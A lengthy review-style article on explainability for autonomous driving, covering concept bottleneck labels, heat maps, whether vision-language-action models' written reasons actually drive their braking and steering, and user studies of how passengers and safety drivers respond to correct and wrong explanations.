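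The precision is low partly because the concepts are rare, just as most fault flags are wrong when faults are rare. Phan-Minh and colleagues tagged 6.2% of their scenarios as close. For a concept that common, 23% precision and 77% recall mean that the label wrongly appears in about 17% of the scenes where the concept is absent. For a concept present in 1% of scenes, the same precision and recall give a false-label rate of only 2.6%. Neither rate would bother an engineer reviewing a recording alongside the video. But a driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road several times an hour will probably stop looking at the display.

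Kenny and colleagues reply that the concepts are supposed to describe how the planner represents the road, and that representation can be wrong. If the planner behaves as though there were a stopped vehicle, a "stopped vehicle" label misclassifies the scene but correctly explains the behavior. The phantom braking near the cone is an example. The reply is convincing when a wrong label coincides with otherwise unexplained braking. It is less convincing for the many wrong labels that have no visible effect, since those could equally be noise from the concept layer.

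They also argue that a missing concept is diagnostic, as it was with the cyclist. How much a driver can learn from a missing label depends on recall. If a planner that takes cyclists into account fails to show the label 23% of the time, while one that ignores them practically never shows it, each missing label multiplies the odds that the planner ignores cyclists by 1/0.23, or about 4.3. A driver who starts with a 10% suspicion should reach 33% after one approach without the label, 68% after two and 90% after three.

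This calculation requires the approaches to be independent, so ten seconds of low values during a single approach count only once. It also uses the average recall, when it should use the recall for the cyclist concept. That recall should be very low for a planner that receives no information about cyclists, because the concept layer can only use information that is in the network. An engineer could therefore have found this fault at a desk, by asking why one concept was so much harder to learn than the others. This use of the accuracy table may be more valuable to a developer than the display in the car.

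CW-Net can only show concepts that somebody has already thought of. Because "close to cyclist" was on its list, it could show that the planner ignored cyclists. It couldn't have shown that a planner ignored an open car door unless a developer had already thought of car doors. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) instead looks for concepts inside a driving model that also scores candidate trajectories. It finds them with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal numbers down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Changing some of these concepts improved the driving without retraining, which is good evidence that they influence the model's decisions. People still have to work out what each discovered concept means, and they can get that wrong.

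### What the user studies measured

The figures for CW-Net come from two versions of the paper, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Result | Figure | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Change in driving scores | Under 1% | Preprint, repeated by Tomov in 2026 |
| Concept precision, recall and F1 | 23%, 77% and 0.31 | Preprint |
| Online study of beliefs | 120 people, agreement of 3.37 against 5.46 | Preprint |
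| Labelled scenes used in training | 130 million | Nature version, according to MIT AeroAstro |
| Online prediction study | 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts | Nature version, according to The Rundown |
| Online study of situational awareness | 99 people | Nature version, according to The Rundown |

In the preprint's online study, people rated their agreement with a wrong belief about why the car had behaved as it did, such as that it stopped for the cone. On a scale of 1 to 7, average agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanations and 5.46 without them. This is a large difference, but 4 is the middle of the scale, so the explanations only moved people from being fairly sure of a false belief to slightly doubting it.

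People can also give up a wrong belief without adopting the right one. A display that only made people suspicious of every obvious explanation would lower this score too. That suspicion would do harm in ordinary driving, where the obvious explanation is usually correct and most cars that stop near a cyclist do so because of the cyclist.

The choice of situations makes this hard to judge. Kenny and colleagues picked the three stops because they were surprising, and they left out a fourth situation. In each of the three, the driver's first belief was wrong, so the explanation could only improve on it. These cases can show that CW-Net's explanations can correct a mistaken belief, but not how often they would lead a driver to abandon a correct one. With a precision of 23%, there would be many chances for that to happen. A fairer test would include routine stops and count both the errors that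 the explanations correct and the errors they cause.

The Nature version goes some way towards this by adding recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. MIT AeroAstro describes the online studies as larger. They were larger than the road tests, but both had fewer participants than the preprint's study of 120. The Rundown reports that people predicted the car's behaviour better with the explanations, and that in the study of 99 people this also held for surprising events. That study compared the explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a tougher comparison than the preprint's control text about learning from human experts, because speed and steering help people predict what a car will do next.

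Predicting behaviour is one of the outcomes that count as help, and it is better evidence than a rating of agreement. But the recordings have a weakness, because a person was driving the car when the team made them and the planner's choices never affected what happened next. Where the planner would have braked for a phantom vehicle, the recorded car drove on. People watching the recordings therefore don't face the situation that makes phantom braking dangerous, in which the car slows down while traffic comes up behind it.

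No version of the work establishes that drivers intervene in time. MIT AeroAstro suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist fault could slow down or take over sooner. The safety driver did become more cautious, but by revising their mental model over several approaches. A driver who reads the display for the first time while the car heads for a cyclist has a harder task. At 30 km/h, the car travels more than eight metres each second the driver spends looking at probabilities.

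According to The Rundown, CW-Net's project page describes it as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting people.

### Do concepts help people catch errors?

Much bigger experiments outside driving give a better idea of what to expect. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested networks that, like CW-Net, first predict named concepts and then base their answer on them. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In another, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. The networks were right on eight of every ten items.

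Unlike the driving experiments with planted faults, these experiments had one group that worked without help and another that saw the network's answer but no concepts.

| Group | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Network's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

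Most of the benefit came from having the network's answer. Adding the concepts raised accuracy by a further two to four percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant in either study. The items the network got wrong matter more for someone supervising a car. On emails the network got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that concepts help people reject a network's wrong answers, but the difference only just reached significance, and people who could also change the concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer. In the bird study, the concepts gave no significant advantage on the network's errors.

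People noticed some of the wrong concepts. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts the network had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. With emails, where judging time pressure is more a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. These results are encouraging for labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle", which anyone can check by looking through the windscreen.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird study, the remaining group reached 86% and did significantly better than people who saw only the network's answer. This may be because the most attentive participants were the ones who used the feature, though excluding non-users made no difference with emails. People who used the feature were also less likely to agree that the system could outperform a novice.

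The participants had unlimited time for each item, and the researchers had checked by hand that every bird concept was visible in the picture. A safety driver has neither unlimited time nor concepts that have been checked this way. An engineer replaying the stop near the cone does have the time, and could use the method of the most successful participants, who changed the suspicious concept to see whether the answer changed.

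## Camera-based driving models: heat maps and written reasons

CW-Net could attach a few concepts to each decision because perception software had already turned the sensor data into a list of road users. A network that drives directly from camera images has no such list. An image of 448 by 280 pixels contains about 376,000 colour values, and an engineer could not tell from a Shapley value for each whether the car braked for a lorry or for its shadow. Researchers have instead tried heat maps, which colour the parts of the image that mattered, and sentences that the model generates along with its trajectory.

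### From the brake command back to the pixels

The simplest heat map uses gradients. An engineer runs the network on one image, picks an output such as the commanded deceleration, and computes how much that output would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest effect get the warmest colours. But a gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes. If the network is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian, brightening a few pixels does not change the command, and the pedestrian may stay dark on the map.

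Grad-CAM, a common refinement, works with feature maps, which are coarse grids inside the network that each respond to one kind of pattern. It gives each feature map a single weight, adds up the weighted maps and drops negative values:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_p} \qquad\qquad \text{heat}_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_p\Big)$$

Here *y* is the braking output, A^k_p is the value of feature map *k* at position *p*, and N is the number of positions.

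Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient over the whole image, so it can highlight a region that had no effect. Suppose an image has only two positions, the back of a lorry and the edge of the road, and one feature map responds to long straight lines. Its value is 1 at the lorry and 5 at the road edge. The braking depends on the map only at the lorry, so the gradient is 0.2 there and 0 at the edge, which gives an average of 0.1. Multiplying the map's values by this average gives a heat of 0.1 at the lorry and 0.5 at the edge, even though the edge did not affect the braking.

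This problem may also occur in practice. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) cites a survey reporting that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights road edges that the driving policy never used, which gives users a false sense of security.

In a well-known sanity check, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and recompute the heat map for the same image. The scrambled network can no longer drive, so a map that explained the driving should change completely. Many maps stay the same, which means they mostly show features of the image, such as strong outlines. In another version, researchers train a network on shuffled labels and check whether the map still stays the same.

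A map that fails this check is useless as an explanation, but a map that passes, and so depends on the weights in some way, could still highlight the wrong object. To find out whether it does, an engineer has to paint plausible background over the highlighted region, rerun the network, and compare the change in braking with the change caused by painting over an equally large region that the map left dark.

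### Attention maps

Many newer networks cut the image into patches and use attention to combine them. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each patch has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The part of the network that computes the trajectory supplies a query (a row of Q). The network multiplies the query by every key and divides the results by the square root of the query's length *d*. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. An attention map colours each patch by its weight.

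A patch's contribution to the output is its weight multiplied by its value, but the map shows only the weight. Suppose three patches show the sky, a parked car and a pedestrian, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If their values for braking are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, they contribute about 0.07, 0.05 and 0.27. The pedestrian accounts for 70% of the total but is the darkest patch on the map. A real network repeats this step in many layers, which makes the weights even harder to interpret.

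Heat maps also leave out every input except the image. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 situations from recorded drives. The full model received images and text giving the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal, and generated its reasoning before the trajectory. Models planned much worse when trained without the speed, path and goal, but almost as well when trained without the reasoning. A model trained with neither images nor reasoning matched or beat the full model.

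In this case attention was a useful guide, because the models attended mostly to the text inputs when they generated a trajectory. But a heat map of the camera image alone would still have had a brightest spot, since software usually scales the colours to the strongest pixel. That spot would not have shown an engineer that the models hardly needed the image. Likewise, if a car stays at a green light because its speed input is zero, a heat map of the camera image will not show the cause.

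### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

Patapati and colleagues conclude that a model should produce its action and its reason together, which they say eliminates mismatches between them. Models that do this are called vision-language-action (VLA) models. In 2018, the BDD-X dataset had already paired driving videos with human-written explanations, and the British company Wayve later built LINGO, a model that commented on driving in words. In September 2026, Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, an open dataset for training vehicles to reason about rare situations.

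*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one such system. The model receives two seconds of video from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It generates a short written reason, then an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, so it outputs braking explicitly.

NVIDIA found three faults in the reasons given in earlier datasets. Some were vague, such as advice to be cautious, which fits almost any trajectory. Some mentioned things that didn't affect the driving, such as sunny weather. Others mentioned events that had not yet happened when the driver acted, because the annotators had watched the whole clip.

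To avoid this, NVIDIA's annotators start from a moment about half a second before the car begins to brake. They watch only the two seconds before that moment and mark whatever might matter, such as a stopped car or a red light. Then they watch the next six seconds and choose at most one of seven speed decisions and one of eight steering decisions. Finally, they write a reason using only the causes they already marked, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant. If the car is second in the queue at a red light, the reason should be the stopped car in front.

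The dataset has 700,000 clips. NVIDIA wants people to label or verify about a tenth of its data and uses large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 to label at scale. GPT-5 also graded a sample of the labels, and its grades agreed with human evaluators' grades 92% of the time.

Even a perfect label is an observer's account of why a human driver acted, so a model that imitates such labels learns to give plausible reasons. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead takes its labels from the internal state of a rule-based planner, including the safety checks and scores that produced the trajectory. These labels accurately reflect how the planner chose the trajectory, but a network trained on them could still learn to produce the sentence and the trajectory separately.

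### Does the reason match the motion?

A reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian" can match the scene, match the car's action, or have helped cause that action. Any one of these can be true without the others.

After the imitation stage, NVIDIA trained a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with reinforcement learning to make its written reasons better match the car's motion. The training used several rewards. For one, a large language model graded each reason from 0 to 5 against the labelled reason. For another, a simple program converted the trajectory into basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "stop", and compared them with the intention in the text. This reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise, including when the program could not interpret the text.

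| Training | Grade of reasons | Agreement with trajectory | Average distance from the human driver's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With rewards for reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

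Rewarding only the written reasons improved the text but made it match the model's driving less often. An engineer who compared the first two versions by their reasons alone would have preferred the one with the less reliable reasons.

The agreement reward corrected this, though about one reason in six still failed the check in the final version. The reward also can't establish whether the text determined the driving, because a model can earn it either by driving as its text describes or by generating a sentence that suits the trajectory it would have produced anyway. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a model whose reasoning determines its actions must pass every consistency check, but that a model can also pass them all while computing its actions in some other way.

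Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, describe a network that computes the decision first and then uses it to select from 21 possible reasons, so the reason cannot have caused the decision. They propose a score that gives credit only when the decision and the reason are both correct. But their 33 acceptable pairs of decision and reason include "stop" with "solid line on the left", which explains why a car doesn't change lanes, not why it brakes.

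Independent tests of larger models gave mixed results. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took every scene in which a model wrote that it would go left or right and checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 and its predecessor Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, neither better than chance.

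The measure may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because they often describe a small nudge within the lane. On a road that bends left, a car can nudge right and still end up on the left. The test covers only steering. An equivalent test for braking would compare the stated speed decision with the accelerations in the trajectory, which NVIDIA's program does crudely.

### Does the reason match the scene?

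Manalu and colleagues tested this by erasing the object that the model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera frame and running the model again. The new text never described the missing object as present. This is good evidence that these models don't simply repeat stock reasons.

Foutter and colleagues ran a harder test, using an image generator to add hazards (fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists) to 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its trajectory was in 15.4%, but both were appropriate, for the same reason, in only 4.6%. In one scene, the model planned to yield to a cyclist but then steered without slowing down.

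Foutter and colleagues trained their own model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent, and it succeeded 7.6% of the time. The 1.6-fold improvement they report amounts to about five successes instead of three in 66 scenes. The models had also not been trained on generated images, and another AI model judged the results.

An object can also be present without being the reason for braking. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) counts an object as a cause if the car would have behaved differently had the object been absent for the previous two seconds. At a green light, the light is a cause of the car's driving on, but a van parked on the shoulder is not. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about such distinctions. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, which is worse than the 45.8% expected from guessing. A general-purpose model with the same language backbone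 reached 70.6%, so training for driving may have damaged this ability. Some of the gap could be due to formatting, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it.

Across the 13 models tested, accuracy on these questions barely correlated with accuracy in predicting the human driver's path (r = −0.1). A developer therefore can't treat good answers about causes as a sign of good driving, or the reverse.

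### Changing the text and watching the trajectory

A VLA model generates its reason before its trajectory, which makes it look as though the reason must have been used. In symbols, the model works like this:

$$P(\text{reason, trajectory} \mid \text{images}) = P(\text{reason} \mid \text{images}) \times P(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{reason, images})$$

The images appear in the last term too, so the model can compute the trajectory directly from them without using the reason. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that models tend to do this because it is easier to learn. In some designs, the part of the model that computes the trajectory doesn't receive the text at all.

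To find out how much the text matters, Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, replaced the model's text and generated the trajectory again. They deleted the text, filled it with meaningless dots, or changed the decision in it. A network may react slightly to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta = D(\text{edited}, \text{original}) - D(\text{paraphrased}, \text{original})$$

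D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. The table gives Δ in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the trajectory moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and test scenes | Text deleted | Dots | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
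| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text in the usual place, but its content mattered much less. Changing the decision in ORION's text to a wrong one had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. AutoVLA's motion had matched its text best, so a model's motion can closely match its text without being much influenced by the content.

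Alpamayo-1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Deleting its text had no more effect than rewording it, but a wrong decision in the text moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres on average and its end point by 2.1 metres. The model apparently doesn't need its written reason to drive, but a false one can still change its path. Manalu and colleagues say the only difference between this model and the Alpamayo-R1 they tested is that this one had reinforcement learning, so that training may have strengthened the text's influence.

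An average shift of 2.1 metres is small compared with the difference between driving on and stopping. A car that holds 10 m/s for six seconds travels 60 metres, while one that brakes from that speed at 2 m/s² stops after 25. If the text fully controlled the trajectory, changing "stop" to "keep speed" would move the end point by 35 metres. The 2.1-metre average could mean that every trajectory moved a little, or that 6% of them moved the full 35 metres and the others didn't move. To tell which, an engineer would need the results for each scene, with edits to speed and steering reported separately.

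In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with others that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and the model's trajectory stayed the same. One scene is not enough to tell how often this happens. *VLADriveBench* (2026) provides a toolkit for running such interventions on other models.

A car that responds only weakly to false text can still be driving well. If the cameras show a child in the road and someone replaces the written reason with "road clear, accelerate", the car should brake anyway. But if the car brakes regardless of the text, the text is a poor record of why it brakes. Developers who want the text to control the car therefore also have to make sure that the text is right.

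### What a reason for braking is worth

If a car brakes and its log contains the sentence "Slow down for the pedestrian ahead", the conclusions an engineer can justifiably draw depend on which tests someone has run.

| Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The video shows no pedestrian | The reason is wrong about the road, but the car may have braked for something it mistook for a pedestrian |
| There is a pedestrian, but the planned trajectory doesn't slow down | The reason does not describe the plan, so something else may have applied the brakes |
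| The reason matches the scene and the braking, and nobody has edited anything | The pedestrian is a hypothesis to test |
| Changing the sentence leaves the braking unchanged | The sentence did not determine the braking, but the pedestrian may have done so through the images |
| Changing the sentence changes the braking | The sentence can influence the braking, and the engineer has to find out why the model generated it |
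| Removing the pedestrian from the images stops the braking | The pedestrian was a cause of this braking, whether or not the sentence played a part |

The last test is usually the most useful. A written reason can be true without having caused the braking, because the pedestrian can lead the model both to brake and to generate the sentence. A false reason can also cause braking, if the model writes that a pedestrian is there and then brakes because of what it wrote. An engineer looking for a fault mostly wants to know what on the road set off the braking, and editing the images tests that directly. The edit has to look realistic, though, or the car may react to the smudge where the pedestrian used to be.

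Even then, the text can fail to match the trajectory. In one scene tested by Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described a nudge right because of a stopped truck. When they removed the truck, the text changed to a nudge left because of another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed roughly the same. They found other such cases but don't report how many.

### The case for written reasons

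Written reasons can make a model drive better, even if they explain its driving badly. NVIDIA trained versions of its model on the same clips with and without reasons. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted trajectories was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's path with reasons and 0.994 metres without. In 75 demanding simulated drives, the car left the road 11% of the time with reasons and 17% without. It had close encounters in 3% of drives with reasons and 4% without, a difference well within the margin of error.

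Generating the reason takes 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds per decision, and a car at 30 m/s travels about two metres in those 70 milliseconds. Much of the benefit of reasons may come from training, since they can help the network learn to detect things that matter. If so, a developer could train with reasons and then stop generating them on the road. The car would respond faster, but it would have no explanation to record.

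Written reasons also make sense to people who could not interpret a Shapley chart, including passengers, police officers and judges. This is an advantage over a heat map, where the viewer has to guess what about a bright patch mattered. But being easy to understand makes a wrong reason easier to believe. None of these experiments tested whether the text helped an engineer find a fault.

Engineers may find written reasons most useful for searching recorded drives. A developer with millions of drives can't watch them all, but a program can find every sentence about a stopped vehicle in seconds, then check whether the perception software also recorded one. It can also find drives in which the text describes a clear road but the car brakes at more than 3 m/s². This mismatch can reveal phantom braking even if the text never influences the car. The search has to be narrow, because if one reason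 in six disagrees with the trajectory, 100,000 clips will contain about 17,000 mismatches, too many to review. Searching only for hard braking on a supposedly clear road should leave a much shorter list of clips, which engineers can test by editing the images and rerunning the model.

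## Explanations given to drivers and passengers, including wrong ones

An engineer can check the explanation "Slow down for the pedestrian ahead" by editing the images and rerunning the model, but people in the car can only look through the windscreen. If they see no pedestrian, they have to decide whether only the wording is wrong or whether the car has failed to detect correctly what is on the road. Researchers have mostly studied this situation by asking people to rate how they feel. A few have measured whether people brake, take over or notice a fault, and these results often differ from the ratings.

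### Flawless driving with wrong explanations

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States videos of a simulated automated vehicle in scenes lasting 10 to 30 seconds. In some, a pedestrian jumped into the road, the car ahead braked sharply or the vehicle hydroplaned on a highway. Others were routine, such as overtaking a cyclist or reversing in a car park. An explanation appeared on the dashboard while a synthetic voice read it aloud.

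Each participant watched nine scenes three times. The driving was identical each time, but the explanation changed:

- Correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants rated their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving, all from 0 to 10. They also said whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control. The researchers dropped three of the 27 scenes because the car drove imperfectly in them. The table gives the averages for the other 24 scenes, with the estimated effect of each error in brackets.

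| Outcome | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 4.59 | 3.48 (−1.08) | 2.71 (−1.85) |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% (−12 points) | 16% (−20 points) |
| Satisfaction with explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 (−3.24) | 2.20 (−4.16) |
| Confidence in the driving | 5.16 | 3.68 (−1.46) | 2.84 (−2.29) |

The standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A wrong reason therefore lowered satisfaction by about 1.3 standard deviations and confidence in the driving by about 0.6. The fall in satisfaction suggests that most people noticed the errors, but they also saw the same scene with the correct explanation, which gave them an unusual advantage. Nobody asked them to identify the errors, so the experiment doesn't provide a detection rate.

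Confidence was 0.45 points lower when the car stated a wrong action that would have caused a crash than when it stated other wrong actions. The researchers never combined a wrong action with a correct reason, so they can't tell whether the action or the reason matters more.

Participants also rated the risk of harm and the difficulty of driving in each scene. For each extra point of average harm, comfort was 0.43 points lower and confidence was 0.22 points lower. People were more willing to rely on the car in more difficult scenes, perhaps because they doubted they could drive better themselves. Unexpectedly, a wrong reason reduced comfort less in the more harmful scenes. This pattern is hard to interpret because it disappeared when the action was wrong too.

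The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether correct explanations raised confidence, wrong ones lowered it, or both. The participants were also young, averaging 24 years old, and watched videos at home. Their general trust in automated vehicles didn't change significantly over the session, but they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well afterwards.

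### When a wrong explanation should lower confidence

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations reduced confidence in the driving, since the driving never changed. But half a minute of good driving says little about rare faults, and a wrong explanation might reveal one. Whether it does depends on how the car produces its explanations. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{faulty})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sound})}$$

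A wrong explanation is evidence that a car has a fault only if cars with that fault give wrong explanations more often than cars without it. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 10% chance that the car has a serious perception fault. If the explanations come from the same perception software that drives the car, a car with the fault might get 30% of them wrong and a car without it 5%. One wrong explanation should then raise the passenger's estimate to 40%. If a separate program writes the explanations and gets 5% wrong whether or not the car has the fault, the estimate should stay at 10%.

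A correct explanation is much weaker evidence than a wrong one. With the same figures for shared perception software, it lowers the suspicion that the car is faulty only from 10% to 7.6%, because a faulty car also gets most of its explanations right. Passengers therefore have good reason to react more strongly to a wrong explanation than to a correct one.

Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist can matter even though the car should brake for both, because the planner could predict, based on a cyclist's speed, that the person will clear the lane sooner than they do. If the dashboard shows "merging right" while the car brakes, the planner may have selected the merge before a backup system stopped the car. The safety driver in Motional's test car was right to become more careful after noticing the low cyclist value, because that value came from the planner.

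Kaufman's participants had no way to know that the researchers had written the explanations themselves. Errors in the explanations were therefore not evidence about the simulated car, but participants couldn't tell. A manufacturer could help real passengers by telling them whether an explanation comes from the driving system or from a separate program. The researchers suggest separate indicators for the two systems, but warn that these could mislead people if the systems are connected.

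### Detail exposes errors

A manufacturer can also avoid visible errors by making its explanations vague. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested this with 39 people who took three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual reality simulator. On one ride, the spoken explanations called every moving vehicle a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. The explanations on the other two rides were detailed, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The wrong explanations revealed perception errors, such as mistaking a car for a van, that never affected the driving.

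Participants rated each ride from 1 to 7. They could also press a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Detailed, 1 wrong | Detailed, 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Many errors made people feel less safe and more anxious than a single error did. People wanted to take over significantly more on the ride with 12 errors than on the ride with vague explanations, but the two rides with detailed explanations didn't differ significantly on this measure. The paper's abstract also states that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the paper's tests don't support this. An earlier study, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*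 (2023), likewise found that exposing harmless perception errors had no significant effect on passengers.

The button presses are the closest measure of how many errors people noticed. The ride with 12 wrong explanations had 11 more errors than the other detailed ride, but only about three more presses. If each extra press was a response to a different error, people reacted to roughly 30% of the extra errors. They may have noticed others without being bothered by them, so the share they noticed could be higher.

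Vague explanations, like the expectation that a car "drives sensibly", are hard to disprove. "Stopping because of the traffic sign" sounds equally acceptable whether the car stopped for a red light or misread a green one. This may matter little to a passenger who has no controls, but a safety driver or remote operator would lose the evidence they need. All of them might still feel as safe as before.

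### How long a supervising driver has

The developers who looked for planted faults in a simulated town could study an explanation before judging a decision, but a driver at motorway speed can't. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary lorry that becomes visible 150 metres ahead, and the controller doesn't brake. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 48 metres, so the driver must start braking within 102 metres, or 3.7 seconds. A takeover of average length leaves about one second of that for reading an explanation. At four words a second, the driver can read "Obstacle ahead" but not a sentence that gives a reason.

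Messages such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" accompany an action, so they can help a driver question unnecessary braking. If the controller misses the pedestrian and keeps going, no braking message appears. A driver can notice this kind of fault only by watching the road or a display that is always on.

Recordings from real roads show how drivers manage without explanations. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. About two thirds of the clips came from cars running their factory driver assistance, and the rest from cars running openpilot, software that controls the steering and pedals. The researchers reviewed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. Where drivers braked or steered, 65.6% had begun before the system disengaged.

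In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A driver who has reacted still needs time to restore a safe gap, so an explanation has to arrive before takeover. These figures don't show that taking over made matters worse, since drivers tend to intervene when a situation is already deteriorating.

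Wang and Zhou also estimated what drivers had expected the car to do. They fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after takeover and applied it to the assisted driving before it. The model depends mainly on looming:

$$\text{looming} = \frac{\text{closing speed}}{\text{gap}}$$

Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, so a car that closes a 30-metre gap at 3 m/s has a looming value of 0.1 per second. Drivers were more likely to disengage the assistance when the car had let looming grow further than the model predicted a human driver would. They therefore seem to compare the car's braking with their own, though the result is only an association.

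### A spoken reason before the car brakes

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) measured how voice messages affected driving in *Why did my car just do that?*. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre simulated route in a car that braked by itself for sudden hazards, such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead" and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", while a fourth heard nothing. The message and the braking were about a second apart.

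Koo and colleagues compared collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last measure differed significantly. Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. They suggest that the message without a reason made drivers feel that the car was responsible, so they became passive even about steering.

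This is weak evidence about braking. Running over the edge of the road is a steering error, and the car handled the emergency braking correctly, so drivers had no braking error to find. The experiment tested three possible effects on each of six measures, so chance alone would produce a result this strong in about one experiment in six, if the tests were independent.

Messages that gave a reason increased drivers' acceptance of the system. Koo and colleagues also report that the full message led to the safest driving but made drivers feel worst. The finding about feelings is doubtful, because the printed scores indicate the opposite on the scale as they describe it.

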